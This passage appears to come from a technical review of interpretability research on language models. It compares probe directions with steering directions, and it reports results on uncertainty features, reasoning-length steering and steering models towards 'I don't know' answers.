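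Even the successful suppression made the model much more confident but only slightly more accurate. Entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205, while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%. If the entropy is in nats, 0.205 is about the entropy of a model that gives one option 96% and splits the rest evenly. The intervention therefore probably made the model more confident in many wrong answers.

The uncertainty result is also partly circular, because the researchers used output entropy both to find the features and to measure the effect of suppressing them. The result shows that the features influence how the model spreads its probabilities, which is close to what an agreement label records, but not that they would lead the model to report doubt or change its answer.

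The null result for error features is weak evidence that the model doesn't use them. These features differed only slightly between right and wrong answers, and the researchers suppressed them one at a time, so other features could have compensated. A feature that only registers a possible mistake might also have no effect on the answer but affect how the model judges that answer when asked. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the features could matter in other tasks or under other interventions.

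### A push that changed the probe's reading but not the model's reasoning

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, report a clearer null result from a preregistered test. They trained probes on 497 olympiad problems to predict the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens a model would write, their measure of difficulty. On held-out problems, the predictions for Qwen3.5-4B had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the actual values.

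They then steered Qwen along the probe's direction at layer 15. The push was two standard deviations of the hidden states' normal variation along that direction, and they applied it to every token of 60 problems. They also tried a random direction. The table shows changes from the unsteered model in log-tokens, with 95% confidence intervals for length:

| Push | Probe reading in later layers | Actual reasoning length |
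|---|---|---|
| Towards "difficult" | +0.187 | −0.003 (−0.114 to 0.111) |
| Towards "easy" | −0.186 | −0.004 (−0.122 to 0.113) |
| Random direction | +0.012 | +0.062 (−0.047 to 0.167) |

A rise of 0.187 log-tokens is a 21% increase in tokens (e^0.187 = 1.21). If reasoning length had changed one for one with the probe's reading, the two pushes along the probe's direction would have produced lengths 0.26 to 0.37 log-tokens apart. The observed difference was 0.001, with an interval from −0.099 to 0.111, so the test was precise enough to rule out an effect that large.

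The push reached the later layers, because the probe outputs there changed. The null result is therefore more informative than it would be if the model had erased the change. The probe apparently detected something that predicts how long Qwen will reason, but changing it along this one direction did not change the reasoning.

Ishraq and colleagues tested the intervention at only one layer and one strength, in one model. Their other analyses suggest that the difficulty information is spread over 20 to 50 directions, so pushing along one of them may have left most of it unchanged. They also note that an earlier study found a direction that did change reasoning length.

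Other studies suggest that readable concepts are often steerable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how accessible 24 concepts were to a linear readout and how far steering could change the output. The two measures correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The accessibility measure accounts for how a concept is organised in the model's output, so an ordinary probe's accuracy might predict steering less well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also found that simple measures of class separation predict how well steering works, but it cautions that an unknown third factor could cause both.

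### Directions that predict and directions that steer

A failed push along a probe's direction may also mean that the researcher chose the wrong direction. In November 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared a whole range of directions for each concept:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two class means, Σ_W describes how hidden states vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction adjusted for within-class variation, which a good probe needs, while a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ.

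The best probe can differ from the mean difference. Suppose again that a hidden state has two numbers that each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8 within each class. The classes differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second, so Δμ = (1, 0). With no added λ, the best probe points along (1, −0.8). It subtracts part of the second number to cancel noise in the first, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88 if the data are normally distributed. But if the model's later layers use only the first number, a push along the probe moves that number only 78% as far as an equally long push along Δμ. The push also changes the second number, which is unrelated to the concept.

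The study tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared directions at strengths that equally disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. For truthfulness, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, but steering along them changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference. The general pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

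These probes came from a formula rather than from training a classifier, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary probes. Still, Ishraq and colleagues steered along their probe's weights, and might have found an effect if they had used a mean difference instead. Miao and Ungar found that the weights of two probes were at right angles, but they steered with a mean difference, so we can learn little about those weights from the steering results.

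The November study also steered the models towards "unknown" on PopQA questions. It called a wrong answer "uncertain" if at most two of five further samples repeated it and "confident" if at least four did, and counted only errors for which no sample was correct. The table gives the increase in "I don't know" replies, in percentage points:

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random push |
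|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Steering turned many uncertain errors into refusals but had little effect on confident errors, which behaved much like correct answers. Agreement labels have the same weakness. The choice of examples may partly explain the steering result. The study built its direction by comparing questions the model answered correctly at least once in six attempts with questions it never answered correctly, but the model had declined to answer 68–92% of the second group, so confident errors were only a small part of the comparison.

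Confident errors may also start further from the point at which the model would refuse. The study recorded the model's most probable reply, so a push along the direction counted only if it made refusing more likely than answering. If the push adds 1 to the log-odds of refusing on every question, the model will refuse a question that starts at −0.5 but still answer one that starts at −3. Measuring the log-odds would show whether the direction has less effect on confident errors.
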